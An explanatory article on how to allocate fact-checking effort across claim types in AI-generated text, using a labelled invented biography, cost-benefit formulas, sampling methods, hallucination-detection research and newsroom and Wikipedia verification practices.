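# Tiering verification effort by claim type in AI-generated factual text

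## Claims, claim types and levels of checking

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes make errors in the biographies, company reports, news summaries and reference articles they write. Researchers call model output a hallucination when it is false or when the available evidence does not support it. Publishers and engineers respond with grounding controls, which are any steps that tie a claim to evidence before release, from a database lookup to a phone call. Uniform checking applies the same control to every claim, while tiering sorts claims into groups and checks some groups more rigorously than others. One obvious way to sort claims is by type, meaning the kind of content they assert, such as a number, a date, a quotation or a person's professional title.

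Tiering is worth considering because checking every claim is expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three models for short biographies and found 26 to 41 separate pieces of information in texts of roughly 110 to 155 words. Human annotation cost $4 per biography. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) paid annotators $3.50 per model response, which took them about ten minutes. Those texts were easy to check compared with deep research reports, the long cited documents that a model compiles by searching the web. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), these reports can hold hundreds of claims, and a specialist may need hours to check a single one. The document-reading programs priced in that paper cost $0.18 to $1.16 per claim, so checking all of a 300-claim report would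 cost $54 to $348.

### One paragraph, eleven claims

Here is an invented biography of 60 words:

> Marta Ellingsen, a widely admired hydrologist, earned her doctorate at the University of Norvik in 1998. Her team tested 212 wells in the Orrin valley. "We found nitrate above the legal limit in 61 of them," she told the Orrin Gazette. The Journal of Valley Hydrology published the findings in 2004, and they led the county to ban winter manure spreading.

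A claim is a statement that could be true or false and that evidence could settle. An atomic claim is the smallest piece of a sentence that someone can check by itself. The biography splits into these:

| | Atomic claim | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ellingsen is a hydrologist | credential (job title) |
| 2 | People widely admire Ellingsen | vague description |
| 3 | The University of Norvik gave Ellingsen a doctorate | credential (degree) |
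| 4 | She received the doctorate in 1998 | date |
| 5 | Her team tested wells in the Orrin valley | event |
| 6 | The team tested 212 wells | number |
| 7 | She spoke the quoted words to the Orrin Gazette | quotation |
| 8 | Nitrate exceeded the legal limit in 61 of the wells | number, inside a quotation |
| 9 | The Journal of Valley Hydrology published the findings in 2004 | citation |
| 10 | The county banned winter manure spreading | event |
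| 11 | The findings caused the ban | causal relation |

Claim 2 barely qualifies, since no agreed evidence could settle it. An editor would cut it or ask who does the admiring.

Splitting sentences into separate claims is worthwhile because a single sentence often contains both true and false information. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If Ellingsen graduated in 1999, a single verdict on the first sentence about her would either reject her degree along with the date or accept the wrong date.

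Claims 7 and 8 come from the same eleven words. Ellingsen may have said "61" to the reporter and been wrong about her own survey, or the survey may have found 61 bad wells while she said "about sixty". Checking both claims requires the newspaper page for the wording and the survey's data for the count. A system that allows only one type per claim might file the sentence under "quotation" and compare it with the newspaper, leaving the count unchecked.

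There is also more than one defensible way to split a text into claims. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran three systems on two sentences, one placing France in Europe and one giving its population as 64.5 million "as of 2026", excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, which writes claims as subject, relation and object, produced four claims, while VeriScore, which keeps modifiers attached, produced two. If only the year is wrong, the text scores 75% under RefChecker's split and 50% under VeriScore's. However, RefChecker's finer split includes the claim "France has a population of 64.5 million", which is hard to check without a year. *TriQua* compromises by keeping the date and the exclusion attached to the core claim as labelled qualifiers and marking each part right or wrong separately.

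*DecMetrics* (2025) also warns that a claim's factuality score changes with the number of atomic claims it is split into. The choice of unit seems to cause more of the trouble than careless splitting does. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. They found one claim that misstated the response, 13 that made no sense out of context, and three omissions. Some researchers avoid splitting altogether. Huang and colleagues judge whole sentences, and a sentence fails if any part of it does.

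### From no check to a human check

The level that takes the least effort is no check at all. It establishes nothing, but it can be sensible where an error would do no harm.

The next level is to have the model check its own claim, either by asking it whether the claim is true or by measuring how consistently it repeats the claim. This can reveal a contradiction or a doubt, but it cannot confirm the claim because it adds no new evidence. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge ChatGPT's biographies from memory, it accepted 90% of the facts, while human annotators had found support for 58%. When it was given Wikipedia passages, it accepted 65%. These results are from 2023 models, and current models have far more factual knowledge, but a model that has learned a falsehood can still accept it when checking its own claim.

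A rule or database lookup compares the claim with a fixed record or tests its arithmetic. For claim 9, a lookup could show that the journal exists and that it printed an article by Ellingsen in 2004, but not that the article is about nitrate. A failed lookup does not prove the claim false, because the database may be incomplete.

Retrieval with an automatic verifier goes further. Software searches for relevant documents, and a verifier (a program or person that judges whether evidence supports a claim) compares them with the claim. A pass means that some findable text agrees with the claim. Prices and quality vary within this level, and a more expensive check is not always better. The $1.16 program that Huang and colleagues built reached the right verdict on 83.4% of their test claims; checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 and the accuracy to 76.3%. Giving a rival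 program a larger search budget raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy (69.1% before, 68.3% after).

Comparison with the primary source means checking the claim against the document it ultimately derives from, which is the Gazette's page for claim 7, the university's degree register for claim 3, and the survey's data table for claims 6 and 8. This is about the best possible evidence for exact wording and for whether a cited article contains the finding. A program can do the reading if it has access to the document, but often it doesn't, because the archive is on paper or behind a paywall.

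The highest level is a human check, in which a person decides what evidence would count, looks for it and weighs it. Claim 11 probably needs this, because council minutes might mention the survey without showing whether the county would have banned winter spreading anyway.

However, human verdicts can't be assumed correct. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among those given to PhD-level specialists working in their own fields. Unassisted, the specialists got 60.8% right. Since 120 of the 143 contained planted errors, more than half of the specialists' mistakes must have been false claims they accepted. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds in which they audited the verdicts and evidence of progressively stronger programs. The evidence in front of them had improved, so a "human check" varies widely in quality with what the human has to work with.

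### Four things that claim type is not

Topic is the subject matter of a text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a safety document for a model release, reports the percentage of claims with factual errors on three sets of prompts: factuality-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Each set contains numbers, names, dates and causal statements, so a reader can't tell from a lower error rate on medical questions whether the model got better at doses or at drug names.

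Severity is how much harm an error does if it is published. A wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong founding year, but many factuality scores ignore the difference. Min and colleagues, for example, state that they give every atomic fact equal weight. OpenAI partly accounted for severity in a 2025 chart of ChatGPT traffic, which shows both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major wrong claim. For the model gpt-5-main, 9.6% of claims were wrong and 11.6% of responses had a major error. With about six correct claims per response, there were roughly 0.6 wrong claims per response, so either most errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses.

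A model's uncertainty varies by model and by claim, and within one model it may be low for one date and high for the next. Claim type is visible in the text, so an editor can use it without access to the model.

Error rates also vary with how obscure the subject is. In *FActScore*, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest. The biographies were all written from the same prompt, so they presumably contained much the same mix of dates, jobs and places. Facts that came later in a biography were also wrong more often. The differences are large enough to make obscurity a serious alternative to claim type for predicting where errors are. A study that compares claim types without accounting for obscurity may attribute errors to dates when they occurred because the subjects were little known.

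### Agreement with a source and truth about the world

A verifier can check whether a given document supports a claim or whether the claim is true. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) calls the first source faithfulness and the second factuality, and points out that a claim can have either one without the other. If the Gazette misprinted 16 as 61, claim 8 agrees with the newspaper but is false. Claim 3 may be true even though the newspaper never mentions a doctorate.

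The distinction changes results a lot. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write it as two rules for an answer *a* and a set of reference answers *R*:

- Faithfulness: flag *a* if it contains any claim that *R* does not support.
- Factual correctness: flag *a* only if it contains a claim that *R* contradicts, or a specific claim that is false.

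Checking for faithfulness and checking for factual correctness give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail missing from the reference. In one study, a person labeled 900 answers for factual correctness, and seven models then judged the same answers. With a faithfulness-style prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers by a small model, Mistral-7B, that the human annotator had judged correct. With a factual-correctness prompt, it flagged 40. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 of the same answers with the first prompt and 24 with the second, so the size of the effect depends on how a judge interprets an ambiguous instruction.

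The details that an answer adds beyond the reference are often dates, names and numbers. A judge that marks details wrong because they are missing from the reference could make these claim types look more error-prone than they are.

Whether to check a claim against its cited source or against other evidence depends on the type of claim. For a quotation or a citation, agreement with the source is most of what the claim asserts. For a research finding, that agreement is not enough because, as Huang and colleagues note, the cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. One practical answer is to record both verdicts. The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, requires one status for whether the original citation supports the claim and another for whether the claim is corroborated as fact. It also specifies that failing to obtain a source does not count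 as contradiction.

### Error rate and error share

The error rate of a claim type is the fraction of claims of that type that are wrong. Its error share is the fraction of all errors in the text that belong to that type. The error share equals the number of claims of the type times its error rate, divided by the total number of errors, so it depends partly on how common the type is.

Take a document with 200 claims:

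| Type | Claims | Wrong | Error rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 150 | 6 | 4% | 60% |
| Quotations | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Names | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 10% |

A claim type's error rate indicates how likely the next check is to find an error. An editor with time for ten perfect checks would find all three bad quotations by checking the quotations, but an average of only 0.4 errors by checking ten numbers at random, even though 60% of the errors are in numbers. The share of errors in each type still matters for judging how many would remain, because an editor who checks only quotations leaves seven of the ten errors in place.

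Real figures show the same gap. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) examined stock-research reports from commercial AI agents and sorted the claims into numeric (including dates) and descriptive. Reports from OpenAI's agent averaged 18.7 numeric claims, of which the cited sources supported 84.9%, and 4.8 descriptive claims, of which they supported 89.4%. The failure rates, 15.1% and 10.6%, are fairly close, yet numeric claims account for about 85% of the failures and would account for about 80% even if the two rates were identical. Failures are claims that the cited source did not support, including those whose links the checking program could not verify, so these are not rates of falsehood.

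Published error counts often give only each category's share of the errors. Mishra and colleagues report that wrong entities made up 48.3% of the errors their annotators detected in three models' responses. Without a count of the entities the models got right, readers can't tell from that figure how likely an entity is to be wrong. The categories also describe the error rather than the type of claim. In their scheme, a wrong birth date is an "entity" error, and a checker can label a claim "invented" only after checking it.

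They argue for unequal effort because a wrong entity is usually evident and can be corrected from one reference, whereas exposing a fabricated one takes a thorough search across several sources. But a tiering rule has to assign effort before anyone looks anything up, using only what is visible in the text. The question is whether some claim types should get more checking than others, and if so, which ones. Decision theory gives a formula for the value of a check, but the answer depends on evidence about whether claim types differ enough in error rate, in severity, or in what a more intensive check would catch to justify the work of sorting them.

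## When unequal checking should beat equal checking

Checking a claim does some good only if the claim is wrong, the check catches the error, and the error would have done harm. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is wrong, *r* the recall of the check (the fraction of wrong claims it catches) and *h* the harm avoided by catching the error. The expected harm avoided is *p* × *r* × *h*. Against this stand the cost of the check, *c*, and the cost of false alarms. A false alarm can only happen if the claim is correct, which has probability 1 − *p*. If the check wrongly flags a fraction *f* of correct claims, and each false alarm costs *k*, then:

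> value of a check = (*p* × *r* × *h*) − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *k*

An editor who can afford every check should run each one whose benefit exceeds its cost. If all claims had the same error probability, recall, harm and cost, either every claim would be worth checking or none would. Factories apply the same rule to incoming parts. They inspect every part if the fraction that is defective exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise they inspect none.

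Most editors can't afford every worthwhile check. With a fixed budget, they should rank claims by expected harm avoided per unit of cost, *prh*/*c*, and check them in that order until the money runs out. In any other order, they would check a claim with a lower ratio while leaving one with a higher ratio unchecked. Ranking also requires less information than the formula above, because it depends only on relative harms. An editor can judge that a false credential is twice as bad as a false number without putting a price on either.

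### Five claim types on one budget

The figures in this table are invented, and they ignore false alarms for now.

| Type | Error rate | Recall | Harm | Cost | Harm avoided per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 0.20 | 0.95 | 500 | 1 | 95 |
| Number | 0.08 | 0.6 | 400 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Date | 0.05 | 0.9 | 200 | 1 | 9 |
| Credential | 0.03 | 0.7 | 800 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Description | 0.02 | 0.4 | 100 | 2 | 0.4 |

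Credentials rank fourth even though a false credential does more harm than any other error in the table. If that harm doubled to 1,600, perhaps because the text describes a practising surgeon, the ratio would rise to 11.2 and credentials would move above numbers and dates.

A high error rate alone does not justify a high tier. In this example, numbers are wrong more often than dates, and a wrong number does twice the harm. But the two types rank almost equally because the check on numbers misses 40% of the errors and takes twice as much effort. If that check's recall fell from 0.6 to 0.55, dates would rank above numbers.

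Citations could lose their lead even if their error rate stayed the same. If most bad citations point to real articles that don't contain the cited finding, a lookup that only confirms that the article exists might have a recall of 0.05, which would lower the ratio from 95 to 5. The ratio would also fall to 5 if each check cost 19 because someone had to buy and read the article, or if the harm were only 26 because the text was an internal draft. Any one of these changes would put citations fourth, behind credentials.

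Suppose a document has 10 citations, 30 numbers, 30 dates, 10 credentials and 20 descriptions. Checking everything would cost 170, but the editor's budget is 50. Checking claims at random until the money runs out would avoid about 582 units of harm on average. If the editor followed the ranking, they would check all 10 citations and 20 of the numbers, and avoid 1,334 units.

Most of that advantage comes from the citations. Without them, the ranking avoids 480 units and random picking 322, so the editor has to account for the effort of sorting. If labelling each of the remaining 90 claims by type took 0.2 units of effort, it would use up 18 of the 50 units, and the ranking would avoid only 307, less than random picking.

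A cheap check can also be enough for a claim type that ranks high. Suppose the program in the table catches 95% of bad citations at a cost of 1, and a person would catch 99% at a cost of 10. Using the person would avoid 4 more units of harm for 9 more units of cost, a ratio of 0.44. After running the cheap program on every citation, the editor should therefore spend the next unit of money on numbers. Choices between levels of checking should be based on the extra harm avoided divided by the extra cost.

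### What false alarms cost

False alarms can also change the order. If the check on numbers flagged 10% of correct numbers and an editor spent 20 units clearing each one, false alarms would add an average of 1.84 units per number checked. The ratio would drop from 9.6 to 5.0, and numbers would fall from second place to fourth. If the editor instead deleted flagged claims without investigating them, the loss of true information should be subtracted from the harm avoided.

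When errors are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the errors caught. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for fabricated or garbled references. They estimate that if 2% of references are wrong, which they consider realistic for a scientific conference, the best independent programs find one real error for every six to ten flags. At the benchmark's rates, if 20 of 1,000 references were wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 9 or 10 errors and flag 49 correct references, while Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 18 errors and flag 151 correct ones. Claude's extra catches are worth the extra false alarms only if a missed error does at least 12 times as much harm as a false alarm.

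A check can also damage a correct claim directly when a model revises its own text. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), checking only selected answers to a set of mathematics problems, instead of all of them, cut harmful changes from 2.2% to 1.0%.

### When claim type is a poor guide

Ranking by type assigns every date the average error rate for dates. Suppose 24 of the 30 dates in the document concern famous events and are wrong 1% of the time, while the other six concern obscure events and are wrong 21% of the time. The average is still 5%, which gives every date a ratio of 9. But the actual ratio is 1.8 for dates of famous events and 37.8 for dates of obscure ones, so the obscure events' dates belong in second place and the famous events' dates near the bottom.

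In this example, error rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points among the dates and 5 points among the five type averages. Type is a poor guide when error rates vary more within types than between them, as they do here. Even so, an editor who could tell famous dates from obscure ones would avoid 1,503 units of harm with a budget of 50, only 13% more than by using type alone. The ten citations account for most of the benefit either way.

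Real claims of a single type can vary even more. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) compared the river lengths given by three models with those in a database. A small Qwen model had an average relative error of 2.5% for the most popular rivers and 80.2% for the least popular. GPT-5's error was 10.1% for the most popular rivers, 3.8% for the middle group and 16.9% for the least popular, so popularity was a weaker guide to its accuracy. In *FactNet* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, got 34.2% of date questions wrong, and an average like this can hide differences as large as those between rivers.

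Popularity is also an imperfect signal. In the same tests by Braslavski and colleagues, a subject's Wikipedia page supported 74% to 88% of GPT-5's claims about popular subjects and 50% to 63% of its claims about obscure ones. The gap shrank by about half when the checking program also read Wikipedia search results, so some of the gap may come from the evidence rather than the model. The effect also varies by model, and Llama 4 Scout's precision in *Beyond Questions* (2026) stayed between 51% and 54% at every level of popularity.

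Some errors become more common as subjects get better known. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), one kind of hallucination rose from 1% of answers about the least popular subjects to 14% about the most popular. Popularity still predicted errors overall, which fell from 95% of answers about the least popular subjects to 48% about the most popular.

Type can also be redundant when a signal that is easier to obtain carries the same information. Suppose names and dates are both wrong 1% of the time for famous subjects and 21% of the time for obscure ones, but only 5% of the names concern obscure subjects, compared with 20% of the dates. Names then have an average error rate of 2% and dates 5%, so type looks informative. Once the editor knows whether the subject is obscure, though, type doesn't help predict errors any further. It may still be very useful for estimating recall,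 harm and checking effort, since a date and a quotation about the same obscure person need different checks and do different amounts of damage if wrong. An editor could therefore reasonably use obscurity to estimate *p* and type to estimate the rest.

A model's uncertainty is another easily obtained signal, but the same uncertainty score can mean different things in different groups. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, studied a rule that checks an answer whenever its uncertainty score divided by the cost of checking it passes a threshold. On programming tasks, the score barely tracked errors in the group with the most expensive checks, although 71% of the answers in that group were wrong. Where an individual score is this weak, the group's average error rate may be the best information available. Setting a separate threshold for each group improved results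 on the programming tasks but worsened them for one of the models on mathematics problems. Yang grouped answers by cost, not claim type, but a grouping by claim type is also worth testing on a sample before relying on it.

### Errors that depend on one another

The ranking so far treats each error as a separate event. That fails when a biography describes the wrong person, because one mistake about identity can make every later claim wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a wrong identity, and a check with a recall of 0.8 takes 2 units of effort. If the mistake did only 300 units of harm, the ratio would be 1.2 and the check would rank near the bottom. If it also made 20 later claims wrong, at 300 units each, the total harm would be 6,300 and the ratio would be 25.2, second only to citations. Confirming the identity also makes the later claims slightly more likely to be correct, which lowers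 the value of checking them individually.

Checking claims one at a time may not catch this kind of error. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a biography of "Dick Hanley" in which a Llama model had combined a swimmer's birth year with the death date of a namesake from American football. Every claim passed because each was true of one of the two men. A biography of "John Hemming" that mixed three people scored 100% when claims were checked separately, but 71% when the checker had to use one person's Wikipedia page throughout. These models are old, and ChatGPT already handled shared names much better at the time, but recall measured on isolated claims still leaves out errors that only appear when claims are read together.

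Severe errors can come in linked groups too. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google, alleging that an AI summary had falsely described him as convicted of several offences, including sexual assault, and as listed on the national sex offender registry. He ended the lawsuit in August 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). An editor who learned that he had not been convicted would have had good reason to doubt the registry claim as well.

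Mapping the dependencies between claims is one way to find the ones that others rely on. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), GPT-4o lists which earlier claims each claim relies on, even if those earlier claims are wrong or the model used them incorrectly. An editor could use such a map to add the harm of dependent claims to that of the claim at the root. The maps aren't fully reliable, since GPT-4o occasionally produced circular ones.

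Most ordinary errors don't seem to spread this way. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) falsified the first sentence of biographies, for instance by changing a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue them. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy over all later sentences rose slightly. The correlation between errors was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. However, this measure subtracts each biography's own error rate, so it can't show whether some biographies are worse throughout. A wrong birth date also usually doesn't change who the biography is about. It seems reasonable to treat most errors as roughly independent and to check identity separately at the start.

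### Random checks in the lowest tier

An editor who never checks descriptions will not notice if the descriptions' error rate changes, for example after a model update. In the invented table, if harm and cost are in the same units, checking a description becomes worthwhile once more than 5% of descriptions are wrong. If a perfect check finds no errors in 60 randomly chosen descriptions, the editor can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. With the table's recall of 0.4, the same confidence would take about 150 checks. Random checks should therefore use a better method than the one normally used for the tier.

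The classical method for dividing a sample among groups is Neyman allocation, which Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021), in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*, trace to Tchuprov in 1923 and Neyman in 1934. It minimises the variance of the estimated overall average for a given number of checks. If type *i* has *N* claims, and *S* is the standard deviation of the outcome within the type, then the number of checks *n* should follow:

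> *nᵢ* ∝ *Nᵢ* × *Sᵢ*

For a claim that is either right or wrong, *S* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)). *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that adding a check to a type that already has *n* reduces the variance in proportion to *N*²*S*²/(*n*(*n* + 1)). Giving each new check to the type with the largest reduction therefore leads to the Neyman proportions. If checks differ in cost, the editor divides *N* × *S* by the square root of the cost.

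Here are three ways to allocate 500 equally expensive checks among 10,000 claims with the error rates, recalls and harms of the invented table:

| Type | Claims | *S* | In proportion to number of claims | Neyman | To avoid the most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 1,000 | 0.40 | 50 | 86 | 500 |
| Number | 3,000 | 0.27 | 150 | 176 | 0 |
| Date | 3,000 | 0.22 | 150 | 141 | 0 |
| Credential | 1,000 | 0.17 | 50 | 37 | 0 |
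| Description | 2,000 | 0.14 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

To catch errors, the editor would spend all 500 checks on citations, where errors are likely and harmful. This would prevent the most harm but provide no information about the other 9,000 claims. To estimate the total number of errors, the editor would instead focus on the claim types that add the most uncertainty to that total, which depends on how common each type is and how variable it is.

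Neyman allocation has only a small advantage over the proportional sample here. With perfect checks, the standard error of the overall error rate is about 1.0 percentage point under Neyman allocation and 1.1 under proportional allocation. The proportional sample also doesn't require the editor to know the error rates in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar distinction between proportional allocation, which minimises an error bound that holds whatever the variability within groups, and Neyman allocation, which can do better but needs an estimate of that variability.

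A bad estimate of *S* can misdirect checking. If 2% of descriptions are wrong, a pilot of ten has an 82% chance of finding no errors. With no errors found, the estimated *S* would be zero and the editor would stop sampling descriptions. Morikawa and colleagues found that rules relying on small pilots could do more than ten times worse than the ideal allocation. Their alternative draws a plausible value of *S* at random for each group before every check, so groups with little data continue to be checked.

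When errors cluster within documents, it is also better to sample a few claims from each of many documents than many claims from a few. Suppose an editor samples 20 claims from each of ten documents, and errors in the same document have a correlation of 0.1. Those 200 claims provide about as much information as 69 independent ones.

The US tax authority, the IRS, runs random audits for estimation and separate audits of suspicious-looking returns for enforcement. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulated several ways to combine the two, using IRS records from 2006 to 2014. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but the estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4%. Purely random audits recovered $12.7 million, and the estimate was off by 1.5%.

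A mixed method gave riskier tax returns a higher chance of being audited and weighted each result by the inverse of that chance. It recovered $41.5 million, and its estimate was off by only 0.4% on average, although individual estimates varied about twice as much as with random audits. An editor can weight claims in the same way. If the editor checks every citation but only one description in 50, each error found among the descriptions counts as 50 in the estimate of the text's total errors.

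## What editors check and what the press gets wrong

Editors were deciding which facts to check most carefully long before language models existed, mostly by judgement and without estimates of error rates or recall. Their procedures show which claims experienced people consider risky. Surveys of published errors are a separate, though imperfect, test of that judgement.

### The full magazine check

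The most thorough procedure comes from magazines, where someone who neither wrote nor edited the story checks it before publication. The journalist Brooke Borel, in *Fact-checking 101*, describes the work in a tip sheet for other reporters. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The writer hands over a nearly finished draft with a comment or footnote giving the source of each fact, plus the recordings, transcripts and papers behind it.
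2. The checker reads the story once for sense, then goes through it again and marks every fact, for example by underlining it.
3. The checker sorts the facts by how hard their sources are to reach. People are usually the slowest, so the checker contacts them first and works through documents while waiting for replies.
4. The checker compares each fact with its source, preferably a primary one, and crosses it off once the two agree.
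5. The checker reports each error with the evidence and a suggested replacement. Corrections that could prevent a lawsuit or serious harm go to the top of the list, and the editor decides which to accept.

The sorting in step 3 changes the order of the work, but checkers still verify every fact. Borel's list of what to check starts with "Everything" and includes things the checker looked up last week. The ranking in step 5 comes after the checking and helps the checker decide which corrections to insist on. Borel would fight for a change if a claim endangers someone or exposes the publication to ridicule, and let a minor point go if it could be argued either way.

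The method varies with the type of claim. Borel compares a quotation with the recording or transcript. If she reads it to the speaker over the phone, she presents it as a paraphrase, because speakers who know they are hearing the exact quotation almost always try to change it. For a technical explanation, she turns the sentence into a question for the expert. For a sensitive personal account, she asks the person to describe the event again and listens for differences. She covers the subject at more length in her book *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking*, whose chapter on types of fact has about twenty headings, including polls, analogies, sports, product claims and "common knowledge".

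CUNY's teaching page *What do you check?* draws on Sarah Harrison Smith's book *The Fact Checker's Bible* and lists two checks for quotations. The checker compares the wording with the reporter's notes and then checks the facts inside the quotation, such as the number of wells in Ellingsen's.

### Checking with less time

Few newsrooms can afford all this. Borel's book distinguishes the magazine model from a newspaper model and a hybrid of the two. According to Mariam Elba's guide for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), full-time checkers are now rare, and reporters are more often solely responsible for checking their own stories, though the legal department has the last word. When a checker is available but a full check isn't possible, the checker and the reporter may agree on which sections to review and how.

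Newspaper editors also rely on noticing what looks wrong. Doug Ward, in *Fact-Checking Checklist*, a handout for editing students at the University of Kansas, warns that a deadline leaves no time to look up every fact. He suggests asking whether each detail is plausible, such as whether a meeting could really start at 12:30 a.m., or whether a story that mentions seven people gives seven names. This takes almost no time per claim, but it catches only errors that look odd, so it will not reveal that Ellingsen graduated in 1999 instead of 1998.

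So the idea that magazines vary the method but check everything holds for the full procedure and breaks down when money is short. Borel's advice for a tight budget is a form of tiering, and most of it fits the ratio of expected harm avoided to cost:

- Potential legal liabilities come first because the harm is large, along with tricky technical explanations, which are easy to get wrong.
- Facts that are easy to look up but also easy to get wrong are worth checking because the error rate is high and the cost is low.
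- Official websites can replace some interviews, which lowers the cost and probably some of the recall.
- The writer takes responsibility for quotations and other information from sources.

The last of these saves the checker's time but doesn't necessarily reduce errors, since the writer may have misheard the quotation. It also depends on the writer having a recording or notes. When a language model has written the draft from memory, the checker has nobody to hand the quotations back to. Elba similarly says that the errors checkers meet most often come from journalists writing from memory, and that they involve names and titles, superlatives, dates, places, figures and quotations.

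### Wikipedia's duty to cite

Wikipedia has no checker who approves an article before publication. Its rules concern what the writer must be able to show. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, in its April 2024 version, a reliable published source must exist for every statement in an article. The writer has to cite that source next to the statement in four cases:

- quotations
- material that someone has challenged
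- material that someone is likely to challenge
- contentious matter about living or recently deceased people

Quotations are the only class on this list defined by claim type. Two of the others depend on whether people dispute the statement, and the last depends on that and on whom the statement is about. A date of birth may therefore need no citation in one article but require one in another because a reader has questioned it.

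The policy therefore requires all material to be verifiable but varies the duty to cite. It also varies how strong the sources must be and how quickly editors should remove unsourced text. An exceptional claim, such as one that contradicts the prevailing view in medicine, needs several high-quality sources. Editors may leave an ordinary unsourced statement in place with a "citation needed" tag, but they should immediately delete unsourced contentious material about a living person. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy also requires editors to be very firm about the quality of sources. The false convictions that Ashley MacIsaac said Google had attributed to him would count as contentious material of this kind. The rule is stricter for such claims because they can do so much harm, and it would make sense even if they were rarely wrong.

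Some Wikipedia editors have proposed finer distinctions in an essay on verifying different types of statement, which has no official standing. The essay separates plain facts, contentious facts, opinions and gossip. Almost any source will do for a plain fact, while a contentious one needs a source with rigorous fact-checking. An opinion must be traceable to the person who holds it, and gossip is unusable whatever the source. The essay also grades the required strength of a citation as low, medium or high. An uncontested statement may need no citation, a friendly disagreement calls for a citation of medium strength, and a heated or unresolved disagreement calls for one of high strength.

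Dispute is a convenient signal, but it misses errors that nobody cares enough to argue about. The essay's example of a plain fact is that a US quarter is one inch in diameter, but the coin measures 0.955 inches. That mistake is harmless, which is some defence of the system, but an undisputed dose or account number could also be wrong.

It is also harder to use dispute to decide which claims to check in text that a model has just generated, because no reader has had a chance to object. Someone has to predict which claims readers would challenge, much as political fact-checkers do when they choose which statements to examine.

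### What sources report as wrong

Researchers studying which claims newspapers get wrong have mostly asked the people in the stories. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota mailed 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them. Jonathan Stray, writing about measuring news accuracy, reproduces a table of Charnley's survey and seven later ones. Charnley's 591 usable stories averaged 0.77 errors each, and 46% had at least one. The later surveys found errors in 41% to 61% of stories.

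The largest study was by Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, and Philip Meyer. They gathered the data in 2002 and 2003, according to AJR, and published in 2005. Sources returned questionnaires on 3,287 of 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers. They reported an error in 61% of those 3,287 stories, and a factual error, such as a wrong name or number, in 48%.

Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the survey with five newspapers in each country. Swiss sources reported factual errors in 60% of 504 stories. Italian sources reported them in 52%, but only 154 of 1,000 replied, so the paper treats the Italian results as exploratory.

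Sources also rated how serious each error was, from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The table gives the percentage of stories with each type of factual error and its average severity. The last two columns show the product of these figures, which is the total severity per 100 stories if each affected story had one error of that type.

| Error | US stories | US severity | Swiss stories | Swiss severity | US product | Swiss product |
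|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 | 63 | 66 |
| Headline | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 | 46 | 64 |
| Number | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 | 36 | 32 |
| Job title | 8.5% | 2.6 | 11.6% | 2.7 | 22 | 31 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 | 19 | 22 |
| Name | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 | 11 | 29 |
| Location | 2.7% | 2.9 | 3.1% | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |
| Date | 2.2% | 3.1 | 3.1% | 3.0 | 7 | 9 |
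| Time | 2.2% | 2.6 | 4.3% | 2.7 | 6 | 12 |
| Address | 1.7% | 3.3 | 2.7% | 3.1 | 6 | 8 |
| Age | 1.4% | 2.6 | 2.6% | 2.2 | 4 | 6 |

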